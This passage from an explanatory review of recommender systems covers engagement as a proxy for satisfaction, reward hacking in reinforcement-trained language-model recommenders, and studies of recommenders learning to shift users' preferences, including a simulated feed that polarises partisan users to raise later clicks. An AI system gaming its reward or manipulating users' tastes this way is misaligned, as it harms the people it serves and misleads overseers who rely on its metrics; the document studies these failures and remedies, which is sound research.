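| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Session length doesn't distinguish content that has become more interesting from content that has become harder to put down, though a 14-item session is worth 7 to the user in the first case and 1 in the second. If the platform can change only how hard the content is to put down, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. Going slightly beyond that setting makes one of the app's heaviest users quit abruptly.

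Moreish content can benefit users in this model, because content that grabs attention may also be more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. At first, session length and the user's benefit both increase, from 10 items and a benefit of 5 to about 12 items and a benefit of 9.7 when p is 0.68. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero when p is 0.93 and sessions are at their maximum of 24 items. A team that checked early on would have correctly found that longer sessions made people happier, but could not have learned from that check when to stop lengthening them.

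The platform in this model is trying to make users happy, not exploit them. It errs only because it takes what they do as evidence of what they want. A company that earns money from viewing time has a further reason to ignore the difference between what users do and what they want. The model assumes that the mix of content stays the same throughout a session and that users' tastes don't change, so neither side learns.

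### When a click hides how much someone cares

Engagement can also be a misleading measure of satisfaction for people who have no inner conflict. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) consider a service that shows two items at a time, each either popular or niche. The user picks the better of the two, or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share of users and −1 to the rest, and their value averages zero over all users. If 1% of users are fans of a niche item, they value it at 99.

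With two popular items on the screen, a user picks one of them 84% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers the chance of a pick to 76% for most users and raises it to almost 100% for that item's fans. However much a fan loves the item, their engagement can rise by only about 16 percentage points, and there are too few fans to make up for the loss among other users. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, the policy with the most engagement never shows a niche item, so the platform never learns who the fans are.

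Their alternative policy begins with one item of each kind and keeps updating the probability that the user is a fan. If the probability drops below its starting value, the service switches to two popular items. For a company that cares only about the present request, this lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises users' total benefit by 29.3%. For one that values each request at 99% of the one before, engagement falls by 0.12% and users' benefit rises by 53.4%, because the service loses engagement to the experiment only once, while fans benefit for as long as they stay. The policy learns from choices that the engagement-maximising policy never offers, without measuring satisfaction.

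The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that fans value a niche item 99 times as much as a popular one. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a different spread of tastes and a platform that didn't know the values in advance. In those simulations too, never exploring could leave users much worse off while barely raising engagement.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, instead presents a model in which engagement and the quality of the match between people and titles rise together. When the recommender has too little information, it falls back on the most popular title. Better predictions direct people to the titles that suit them best, and some who would have watched nothing now watch something. The two models are compatible because serving a person's tastes is good for engagement once the service knows them, but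 learning those tastes can reduce engagement measured over a single week.

### Does behaviour show what people want?

One objection is that what people do may be better evidence of what they want than what they say. Watching a film takes two hours, while telling a survey that one would like more documentaries takes almost no effort. Someone who says this and then happily watches comedies every night may simply prefer comedies. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), another study of Netflix, remarks that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues accept the basic point for users without an impulsive side, whose sessions in the simple model get longer only when the content holds their interest for longer.

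The dispute is partly about how often people act against their own judgement. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that logs contain a disproportionate number of quick, emotional reactions, especially where people respond to many items. The dispute is also about which of a person's preferences should count. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective preferences as the real ones, which is an assumption about values that log data cannot confirm.

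Retention should be better evidence of satisfaction than watch time, because opening an app tomorrow is a more considered choice than letting the next video play. But in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, retention shows only whether the user's benefit is above zero. If the benefit falls from 5 to 1, the user keeps coming back, so retention doesn't change until the user leaves.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) agrees that optimising proxies often ends badly but disputes a standard explanation of why, which comes from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, many features of the world matter, a proxy includes only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, because any resources still spent on it could go towards a feature the proxy includes. Neth accepts this step but denies that the result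 must be worse than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and it excludes any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get.

In a version of Neth's example adapted to a video service, the true value is the sum of two features, entertainment and accuracy. The service can raise either one, but each further unit takes twice the resources of the last. If it maximises entertainment alone, it ends with 4.25 units of entertainment and no accuracy. The true value therefore falls if the service began with three units of each, but rises slightly if it began with two of each.

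Neth therefore proposes a condition that depends on the starting point. Optimising a proxy eventually causes harm if the present situation includes some of a feature the proxy omits, and every achievable situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. By this standard, a service that now shows items at random might gain from optimising clicks without limit, while one with years of careful editing has more to lose. The result doesn't predict how soon the decline begins.

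Proxies can do a lot of good before that point, so Neth considers a policy of optimising one until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This works only if the company can tell when things are getting worse without relying on the proxy, which will still be going up.

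## Are rule-based rewards harder to game than learned ones?

When a trained model calculates the reward, a recommender can raise its reward by exploiting that model's mistakes. A simple rule leaves fewer mistakes to exploit. The usual rule checks whether the recommender predicted the next item in the log. This check is similar to the one used when training language models on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

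### Rewarding a group of guesses

The recommenders in these studies are language models that read a list of the user's recent items and generate the title of the next one, or a short code for it. In supervised training, the model learns to give a high probability to the item that came next in the log. In reinforcement learning, it generates items itself and learns from the reward each one gets.

The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each user, the model generates a group of items, typically 16, and the algorithm compares each item's reward with the rest of the group:

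A_k = (r_k − r̄) / s

Here r_k is the reward for item k, r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_k is the item's *advantage*. The update raises the probability of items with a positive advantage and lowers that of items with a negative one. A penalty also discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, compared four rewards for ReRe, a method developed at Alibaba and the National University of Singapore. The first, a rule, gives 1 for the logged next item and 0 for anything else. The second adds a penalty for wrong items that grows with the model's confidence. The third uses an OpenAI text model to measure how similar an item's text is to the logged item's. The fourth, a *collaborative reward*, is the score that SASRec, a conventional recommender,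 gives the item for this user.

Suppose the log shows that a shopper bought a printer and then paper. The model generates four items, in order of confidence: ink, a cable, paper and a lamp. The penalty for a wrong item at rank ρ is proportional to 1/log₂(ρ + 1), scaled so that the penalties add up to 1. The wrong items are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so their unscaled penalties are 1, 0.63 and 0.43.

| Item | Rule | Advantage | Rule with penalty | Advantage |
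|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0 | −0.58 | −0.49 | −0.83 |
| Cable | 0 | −0.58 | −0.31 | −0.52 |
| Paper | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.71 |
| Lamp | 0 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.36 |

Both versions make paper more likely to be recommended. The penalty also lowers the probability of ink more than that of the lamp, much as training on hard negatives would, even though ink is a sensible recommendation for someone with a new printer.

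### Rewards that rose while accuracy fell

Tan and colleagues tested the rewards on two Amazon datasets, Industrial and Toys. The table shows how often the logged next item was among the top ten, with NDCG in brackets. The last row shows SASRec used as the recommender itself.

| Reward | Industrial | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with rank penalty | 17.07% (0.126) | 11.25% (0.076) |
| Rule | 17.05% (0.122) | 10.86% (0.073) |
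| Text similarity | 5.87% (0.039) | 5.56% (0.031) |
| SASRec's score | 8.89% (0.041) | 4.37% (0.020) |
| No language model, SASRec alone | 10.88% (0.081) | 5.81% (0.037) |

The rule worked well compared with the best earlier language-model recommenders, which reached 15.3% on Industrial and 9.4% on Toys. In the runs with text similarity and SASRec's score, the reward kept rising while NDCG fell. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking and say the rule is robust because it can be checked.

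However, the test favours the rule because it counts how often the model finds the logged next item, which is also what the rule rewards. The falling accuracy therefore shows that the learned rewards stopped tracking logged choices, but it does not show that shoppers would have been less satisfied.

The last two rows are harder to explain away because a model trained to earn high scores from SASRec should recommend about as well as SASRec, but it did clearly worse on the same test. This may be partly because these runs started from a general language model with no supervised training on shopping histories.

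Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *MiniOneRec* with models that generate item codes. They also chose the rule with the rank penalty. When they replaced the penalty with SASRec's scores, accuracy dropped significantly while the reward kept rising, which they hypothesize was reward hacking. The two studies share several researchers, so this is not an independent replication.

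Some of the trouble may come from the algorithm rather than the reward. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's push against below-average items can grow without limit, so a few of them can dominate training. The paper's version of GRPO caps this push and trained more stably on rewards from a teacher model.

### How a personalised score produced the same recommendations for everyone

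Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, looked for the part of SASRec's score that causes the problem. They split the score r(u, i) for user u and item i in two:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is the item's average score over many users' histories, and ε(u, i) is this user's score minus that average. A product that SASRec scores highly for nearly everyone has a high m(i).

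One study took a language model with half a billion parameters that had already had supervised training and trained it further on Amazon's Beauty and Sports data. It counted how many different products the model ranked first across all test users. Training with SASRec's scores cut this number from 1,317 to 837 on Beauty and from 840 to 169 on Sports, which had 19,679 test users. The study calls a fall of at least 30% *exposure collapse*.

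| Reward | Beauty: next item in top ten | Beauty: different first-place items | Sports: next item in top ten | Sports: different first-place items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.51% | 1,317 | 4.73% | 840 |
| Random numbers | 8.49% | 1,313 | 4.76% | 840 |
| Rule with rank penalty | 8.76% | 1,659 | 4.95% | 788 |
| SASRec's score | 8.43% | 837 | 4.18% | 169 |
| Item averages only | 3.18% | 32 | 3.06% | 15 |
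| Score minus item average | 8.13% | 1,830 | 4.33% | 699 |

On Beauty, the change in accuracy was within the noise, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the collapse. Random rewards changed almost nothing, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the collapse. SASRec's own recommendations are not narrow either, since it put 3,407 different products first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports when it ranked the catalogue directly.

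Training on item averages alone left just 32 first-place products on Beauty. Training on the rest of the score, which the study calls *per-item centring*, raised the number to 1,830. A group of four products with invented scores shows how averages can have this effect even when the scorer knows the user's taste:

| Product | Average score | This user's score | Advantage | Score minus average | Advantage after centring |
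|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling shampoo | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.85 | −0.4 | −0.44 |
| Beard oil | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1.07 | 2.5 | 1.54 |
| Nail polish | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.34 | −1.5 | −1.20 |
| Hand cream | 2.5 | 2.9 | −0.59 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

This user's highest score is for beard oil, and SASRec would recommend it. But the update raises the shampoo's probability almost as much as the beard oil's, although the user likes the shampoo less than most people do. The shampoo also scores above the group average for most other users, so nearly every update that includes it makes the model more likely to recommend it. After centring, the model learns to recommend the shampoo only to people who like it more than usual.

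Varying the correction gave further evidence that item averages are a cause. Doubling their weight in the reward reduced the number of first-place products on Beauty to 358, and the number rose at every step as the weight fell to zero. Correcting only the 1% of items with the highest averages produced 27% to 44% of the full effect. The averages partly reflect popularity, but centring worked better on both datasets than a penalty on popular items.

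Centring lowered accuracy on Beauty significantly below that of the starting model. Dividing each centred score by how much that item's score varies between users gave better results on Sports, with 1,652 first-place products and 4.64% accuracy, but accuracy on Beauty was still only 8.18%.

Making the penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times larger barely helped. It raised the number of first-place products from 837 to 847 on Beauty and from 169 to 192 on Sports. This penalty uses a different formula from the χ² penalty that limited reward hacking in traffic and insulin simulations, so these results don't show that the χ² penalty would fail too.

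The collapse also occurred with three other conventional recommenders as scorers. With two larger language models on Beauty, the number of different products ranked first fell by 23% and 41%, while accuracy rose slightly. Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on whether variety is part of the goal. But for users whose next item was moderately popular, using SASRec's scores also reduced accuracy, with the hit rate falling from 3.5% to 3.2% on Beauty and from 1.2% to 0.5% on Sports.

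*OxygenREC-v2* (2026), which describes an industrial recommender, points out another weakness of learned rewards, a form of the support problem. A ranking model trained on logs is unreliable for suggestions unlike those in its data, so the recommender can raise its score without making better suggestions.

### What the rule gets wrong

The rule also narrowed recommendations on Sports, though much less. The number of different products ranked first fell from 840 to 788, but the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top ten rose from 27% to 30%. With a different item coding, the number of products ranked first fell from 463 to 406, and the share in anyone's top ten fell from 16% to 15%. The comparison with SASRec's scores in the table is not exact, because the rule's run used a higher learning rate.

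Rewarding a model for matching the user's next purchase encourages safe guesses. Suppose 30% of people with a certain history buy ink next, 25% buy paper, and the rest buy many different things. A model that generates one item earns the most reward by always guessing ink. This could explain some of the narrowing on Sports, though Li, Li and colleagues did not test it.

A more basic objection is that recommendations can't be checked against a correct answer the way mathematics problems can. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* that any reward in this setting derives from logged clicks and purchases, which carry the log's selection bias. If an old recommender never displayed the product a shopper would have liked best, the rule gives a model 0 for suggesting it, but gives 1 for suggesting a product the shopper bought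 and regretted. The rule's check of whether an item matches the log is hard to game, but the resulting reward still reflects the log's gaps and errors.

Many generative recommenders pass hundreds of candidates to a separate ranking model, but studies usually check only the first ten. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model using the rule with the rank penalty and looked further down its list. On an Amazon dataset of office products, NDCG for the top ten rose from 0.116 to 0.126, but the share of shoppers whose next item was in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. Four other datasets showed the same pattern, though the top-500 share fell by at most 1.5 points.

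The log records only one next item, so the rule treats every other item in the group as wrong. In the printer example, the model generates ink for many printer owners, but few of them bought it next. The penalties add up until ink drops out of the list even for people who did buy it. Removing all the negative advantages eliminated the loss, but also the gain at the top of the list. The team instead kept the penalties within the group and added a term that preserves the earlier order of items outside it. This recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost on office products and kept the improvement in the top ten.

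### When no guess matches

If none of the items generated in a group matches the log, the rule gives them all a reward of 0. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. The rank penalty doesn't help, because the released code for MiniOneRec switches it off in such groups. At the start of training, Chen, Yang and colleagues found a match in 37% of groups on office products but only 11% on sports products.

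Matches were even rarer in *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study using posts from Facebook Groups. About 95% of groups contained no match. Reinforcement learning with the rule lowered the hit rate from 6.67% to 6.51%, and adding a reward for ranking the right post higher gave the same result. The researchers suggest partial credit for near misses, such as a post whose code shares its first two parts with the logged post's code. Partial credit would give the model more to learn from, but it is a similarity score, and text similarity was one of the rewards that rose as accuracy fell in ReRe. None of these studies tested whether partial credit would have the same problem.

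### Using a learned reward selectively

Learned scorers can still be useful for choosing among finished suggestions. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that showing the OneRec model's own top choices raised time spent in Kuaishou's app by only 0.01%. The 0.54% gain that Kuaishou reported came from letting a learned reward model choose among OneRec's candidates. The recommender cannot adapt to the scorer's mistakes here, because the scorer only picks from a fixed list.

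Xu and colleagues at the online retailer JD.com asked when such a scorer is also safe to train on. They had their language model propose 50 products per shopper, then had the company's ranking model reorder them. This barely improved the average position of the logged next item, from 15.8 to 15.3. With 128 products, reordering made the position slightly worse.

The ranker seemed much more useful when the language model had put the logged item outside its top third, moving it from position 30.1 to 18.7. Part of this gain is automatic, because selecting cases where one ranking did badly makes any other ranking look better. Even a random order would have moved the item to about position 25. The rest of the gain suggests that the ranker used information that the language model did not.

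The AdaGRPO method therefore uses the ranker's reward only when the language model has ranked the logged item low and the ranker places that item near the top and unrelated items near the bottom. Otherwise, the model learns only from the logged item, as in supervised training. The hit rate rose from 11.0% to a peak of 12.2%, then fell to 11.6% by the end of training. In a live test, product page views rose by 0.43%, and clicks and viewing time also increased.

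This live result is better evidence than the offline tests of ReRe and MiniOneRec, which used public review data and mostly small models, but it still measures behaviour, not satisfaction. The second condition makes the learned reward safer by requiring it to agree with the log. However, the method therefore ignores the ranker whenever the ranker strongly prefers a product the shopper didn't choose, even if the shopper never saw the better product.

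## Can a recommender learn to change its users' preferences?

Most of the methods so far treat a user's tastes as fixed and try to find items that match them. But tastes change, partly because of what people watch. A recommender rewarded for engagement over weeks, instead of for each response separately, can increase its reward by making its users easier to engage, even if nobody intended it to.

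Suppose a user clicks on 30% of cooking clips and 10% of celebrity gossip clips. Each gossip clip shown raises the chance of a click on the next one by five percentage points, up to a limit of 60%. Over 30 recommendations, always showing cooking gets 9 clicks, while always showing gossip gets about 15. Gossip has fewer total clicks at first, the same number by the ninth clip, and more after that.

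Reinforcement learning over a long horizon maximises a discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A *one-step learner* has γ = 0, so it compares only the immediate click rates, 30% for cooking and 10% for gossip, and shows cooking. If the recommendations go on indefinitely, always showing gossip yields more discounted clicks than always showing cooking once γ exceeds about 0.82. The reward is clicks in both cases, and the objective doesn't include users' tastes. To learn to show gossip, the algorithm only needs data in which showing gossip today leads to more clicks later.

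A one-step learner can still change users' tastes. If cooking clips also make people fonder of cooking, a feed full of them will narrow users' interests. The recommender would have chosen the same clips if tastes never changed, so this feedback loop gives it no incentive to change them. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes an economic model of such a loop by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto. In the model, a platform pursues immediate engagement while repeated exposure changes what people like. The platform's predictions can become very accurate even as the service becomes less satisfying.

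Some live services already reward recommendations for their longer-term effects. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards at Pinterest that credit a recommendation for what happens afterwards, including deeper sessions and people using the service for things beyond their established interests. These rewards improved engagement and retention in A/B tests.

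### When a one-step learner acts on later rewards

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that making a recommender short-sighted can fail to remove its incentive to change users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to change users is *revealed* if the algorithm learns to act on it and *hidden* otherwise.

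In one test unrelated to recommendation, a learner chooses at each step whether to "cooperate" with its future self, which lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. A learner trained only on the current reward should never cooperate, and ordinary one-step learners almost never did.

*Population-based training* changed the result. This common tuning method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores at selection, so the procedure copied them. Cooperation became common when populations were large and replacement was frequent, even though each learner's objective still covered only one step.

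Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward of each action, sometimes failed without any such tuning. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so the algorithm credited the current action with a reward that came from the previous one. Recommender logs could cause the same confusion, because gossip gets a high click rate among people who have already seen a lot of it.

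Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. They assumed that seeing an article at the top of the page always increases a user's interest in that type of article, and that how often people use the service depends on how much the top article interests them. Users' interests would therefore shift anyway, so they tested whether population-based training made them shift more. It improved click prediction faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. In most runs, a single type of user eventually dominated the audience.

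As a remedy, they rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that any learner that made a sacrifice would not collect the benefit. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

Companies may run a similar selection process without calling it one. If they repeatedly launch whichever model has the best retention after a month, they select for effects that play out over a month, even when each model learns from single clicks. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the same mechanism.

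### Polarising simulated voters

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw the causal path that creates the incentive:

recommendation → user's preferences → response to a later recommendation → later reward

Designers intend a recommendation to earn reward through the user's response to it. Whenever recommendations can affect preferences and preferences affect later clicks, a recommendation can also influence reward by changing the user's preferences, which is a by-product of the design. *User tampering* is "learnable" if changing preferences in some way would raise the expected reward. A policy "exploits" it if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

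They tested this with a simulated news feed that makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users has a click probability for each source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 10% chance for the other two. The simulation assumes that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click articles from their own side, up to 75%. This assumption simplifies a finding from research on real social media users.

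A Q-learning recommender trained on these users learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, which few users clicked. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not been trained on, but not on centrists, whose preferences it could not usefully change.

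Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If 20 left-wing articles follow, the recommender gains more clicks than it loses as long as the right-wing article raises the user's click rate on them by more than 1.5 percentage points.

A much simpler policy earned about as much. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further reason for concern, because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy although a safer one was nearly as good. But the advantage of tampering was also small, even in a simulation designed to make tampering possible, so a modest penalty might have been enough to remove it.

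### Penalising changes in taste

One possible remedy is to reward the recommender according to a fixed model of the user's preferences, so that it gains no reward by changing the real ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a model goes out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed that suited their old interests.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a less rigid version. Its training objective adds up three scores for the items a user chooses: how much the user values them now, how much they would have valued them with their initial preferences, and how much they would have valued them if their preferences had developed under a random feed. The random feed stands in for having no recommender. This objective limits how far users' tastes move, unlike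 the earlier χ² penalty, which limits how far a new policy's choices move from the old policy's.

They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The simulation also makes people choose more predictably when their preferences lie near certain directions, which gives a recommender a reason to push them there. All the users started near the same point:

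| Value of chosen items, judged by | One-step | Long-horizon | One-step, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but the items people chose had no value under their initial preferences. The one-step recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty kept the long-horizon recommender close to the initial preferences but reduced its engagement by 30%, to below that of the one-step recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this engagement "slightly lower", but most companies would consider a 30% loss large.

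A real service can't observe preferences, so the team also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. The model correctly ranked the penalised long-horizon recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's total as 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. The method also needs an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices. The team deliberately built an environment in which manipulation is rewarded, and acknowledge that not every real setting will be like that.

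### Why logs can't settle the question

Logs record users' choices but not the preferences behind them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their logs are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics.

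People may also change their behaviour without changing their tastes. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) studied listeners on an experimental music service. Some were told that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and some that their behaviour would determine the new artists they got at the end. When listeners click "like" to shape their later recommendations, the log looks as if their tastes have changed.

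Measuring a recommender's influence also requires knowing how the same person would have developed under another policy. Importance weighting can't easily estimate this, because the weights multiply over months of recommendations, as they do across the items in a long list. Even a perfect estimate would describe the person's clicks rather than their preferences.

Researchers therefore have to model how tastes change. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), they either borrow a theory, for instance from psychology, or learn the pattern from data. These models are hard to check because real datasets don't mark when someone's tastes changed. In *A Benchmark Suite for Online Learning of Non-Stationary User Preferences*, Bunescu (2026) had to use heuristics to find such moments in a large collection of book recommendations. Bunescu also compared eight algorithms and found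 that models that predict ratings well don't necessarily track preferences well.

Even a large randomised experiment can fail to settle whether a recommender can learn to change its users' preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a week-long campaign on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Each user in the treatment group got at most one boosted video. Late-night use rose by 14.75% that week, and eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

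Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed an existing taste for celebrity content, which the recommender had been undersupplying. For weeks afterwards, the treatment group's feeds showed more of the topics popular among celebrity fans, such as games, and less about books. But users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. Either better matching or a greater fondness for the app could explain this. Viewing of live streams, which the video recommender doesn't control, did not increase, which makes greater fondness less likely but doesn't rule it out. The data can look very similar whether the recommender discovered a taste or created it.

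### Evidence from real people

Experiments that ask people what they think avoid some of these problems, though most measure beliefs rather than preferences. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube. In three of them, after each video about gun control or the minimum wage, some participants got two recommendations from each side, while others got three that matched the last video's side and one that opposed it. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, but most of the estimated effects on policy opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were small (0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1). Sessions lasted about 23 minutes on average, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

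A longer experiment did find changes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

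Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch to the chronological feed. Earlier studies that found no effect from switching an algorithm off may therefore have tested people it had already influenced. The estimates for switching it on come from only about 1,200 participants, all of whom had previously chosen the chronological feed, so they may not apply to typical users.

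*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment on a miniature social network. About 1,000 people read feeds compiled from posts that another 500 had already responded to. The most engaging posts struck readers as interesting and insightful but tended to leave them with less accurate beliefs. The effects varied considerably by topic.

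Recommendations don't always lead people towards more extreme material. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) describes a study which found that someone following YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically watch.

There is less evidence about tastes. *Ex2Vec* (2023) used streaming logs to study how listeners' interest in newly released songs changes with repeated plays. The study used new songs because growing interest in them is more likely to come from listening than from earlier familiarity. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in which users of the film site MovieLens answered questions about films they had not yet seen. Recommendations changed what they expected of a film and made them more likely to watch it. A later paper on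 the experiment, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, found that the effect was stronger among less experienced users. These users learned something about the film, which is different from coming to like another kind of film.

Together, the experiments show that a feed can change some of its users' beliefs and habits, but not that any live recommender has learned to do this because it improves the recommender's score on its training objective. Showing that would require comparing the recommender's policy with one trained where recommendations could not affect preferences, which so far has been possible only in simulation.

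### Which changes count as manipulation?

Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of user tampering depends on why a policy makes a recommendation, not on whether the user benefits. Suppose a music service keeps playing jazz to someone who skips it, because listeners who acquire the taste stay subscribed for years. Even if this listener comes to love jazz and is delighted, the service has exploited user tampering, because it would not have played the jazz if tastes were fixed. A one-step recommender that narrows someone's interests to a single genre has not exploited user tampering, even if the person ends up unhappy.

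Carroll and colleagues look at the outcome instead, so their measure would flag both cases if the listener's tastes ended up far from where a random feed would have left them. They intend this as a cautious warning and accept that it will also flag harmless changes. The measure's baseline is a random feed, taken as the natural way for tastes to develop, although few people would choose one. It would also flag a service that helped someone discover a lasting interest.

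Krueger and colleagues want to remove a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences without creating an incentive to preserve them. They don't object to people changing their minds because of good arguments or evidence. But click logs don't show whether an argument was good, so an engineer can't easily design a reward that treats these changes differently from others.

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) proposes giving more authority to what users deliberately ask for. If a person asked for jazz, for example, the service could keep playing it even after the first few skips. In October 2026, Facebook introduced controls that let people describe their interests in their own words, though it combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner asks what should happen when such an instruction conflicts with what the person does next. This is partly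 the problem of inconsistent preferences again, but the feed may also influence what people ask for.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve has the same weakness. Someone who has come to love jazz will probably approve of the recommendations that led to it, and someone who has come to love gossip may too. Carroll and colleagues count both earlier and later preferences in their objective to avoid relying on either alone. They gave the three scores equal weight, but a service that put more weight on current preferences would allow larger changes, and nobody can tell from click logs which weighting is right.

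## What do studies of live platforms show about engagement and satisfaction?

Researchers can ask people whether they are glad of what they saw, which click logs don't show. Many of these studies concern Twitter, now called X, because it has long offered two feeds for the same account. The "For You" feed ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them, while the "Following" feed shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first.

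News reports about these studies often run three claims together. One is that the ranked feed *amplifies* some kind of post, meaning that it shows more of it than the chronological feed would. Another is that users say they don't want those posts. The most serious is that the feed does harm, for instance by leaving people unhappier or more hostile than they would otherwise be. Each claim needs its own evidence:

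| Design | Can it show amplification? | Stated dissatisfaction? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect both feeds from the same account | Yes | No | No |
| Ask users about each post in both feeds | Yes | Yes | Only immediate reactions |
| Assign users at random to one feed for weeks | Yes | If the survey asks | Yes, over that period |
| Have randomly chosen users leave the platform | No | No | Yes, but not which part of the service causes it |

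### Two timelines for the same person

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological feed for 806 American users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline and covered the screen while it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participant then answered questions about all of these, usually about twenty tweets, in random order.

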